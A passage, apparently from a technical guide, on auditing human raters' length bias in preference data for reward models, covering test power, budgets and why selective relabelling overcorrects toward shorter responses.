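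The buyer would rewrite the instructions unnecessarily only if an unbiased pool failed both edited-pair tests in the same direction, which would happen in about one project in 800. Requiring both tests to fail also lowers power. Each test has slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.3, so both detect it only about two thirds of the time. Using 800 judgments per cue in the first test and 600 in the second would raise the combined chance to about 85%, but would require 1,400 more judgments.

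A fixed order also wastes some money when early results are clear. A method such as JABER could choose each step as results arrive, but it would first need estimates of how biased each source is. A buyer with almost no budget could start with 20 raters who each judge one edited pair. This would have an 86% chance of detecting the bias of 1.5 but would usually miss one of 0.3.

If the audit calls for relabelling, the buyer should include every pair in the first batch that differs on the cue, whichever response won. Rechecking only the suspicious labels, those that favoured the longer response, would save money but overcorrect the bias. In the running example, unbiased raters who relabelled only those pairs would reduce the longer response's share of wins from 77% to 42%, when the correct share is 50%. The first raters' mistakes in favour of shorter responses would stay in the data, and the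 new raters would add more, so the reward model would learn to prefer shorter responses.
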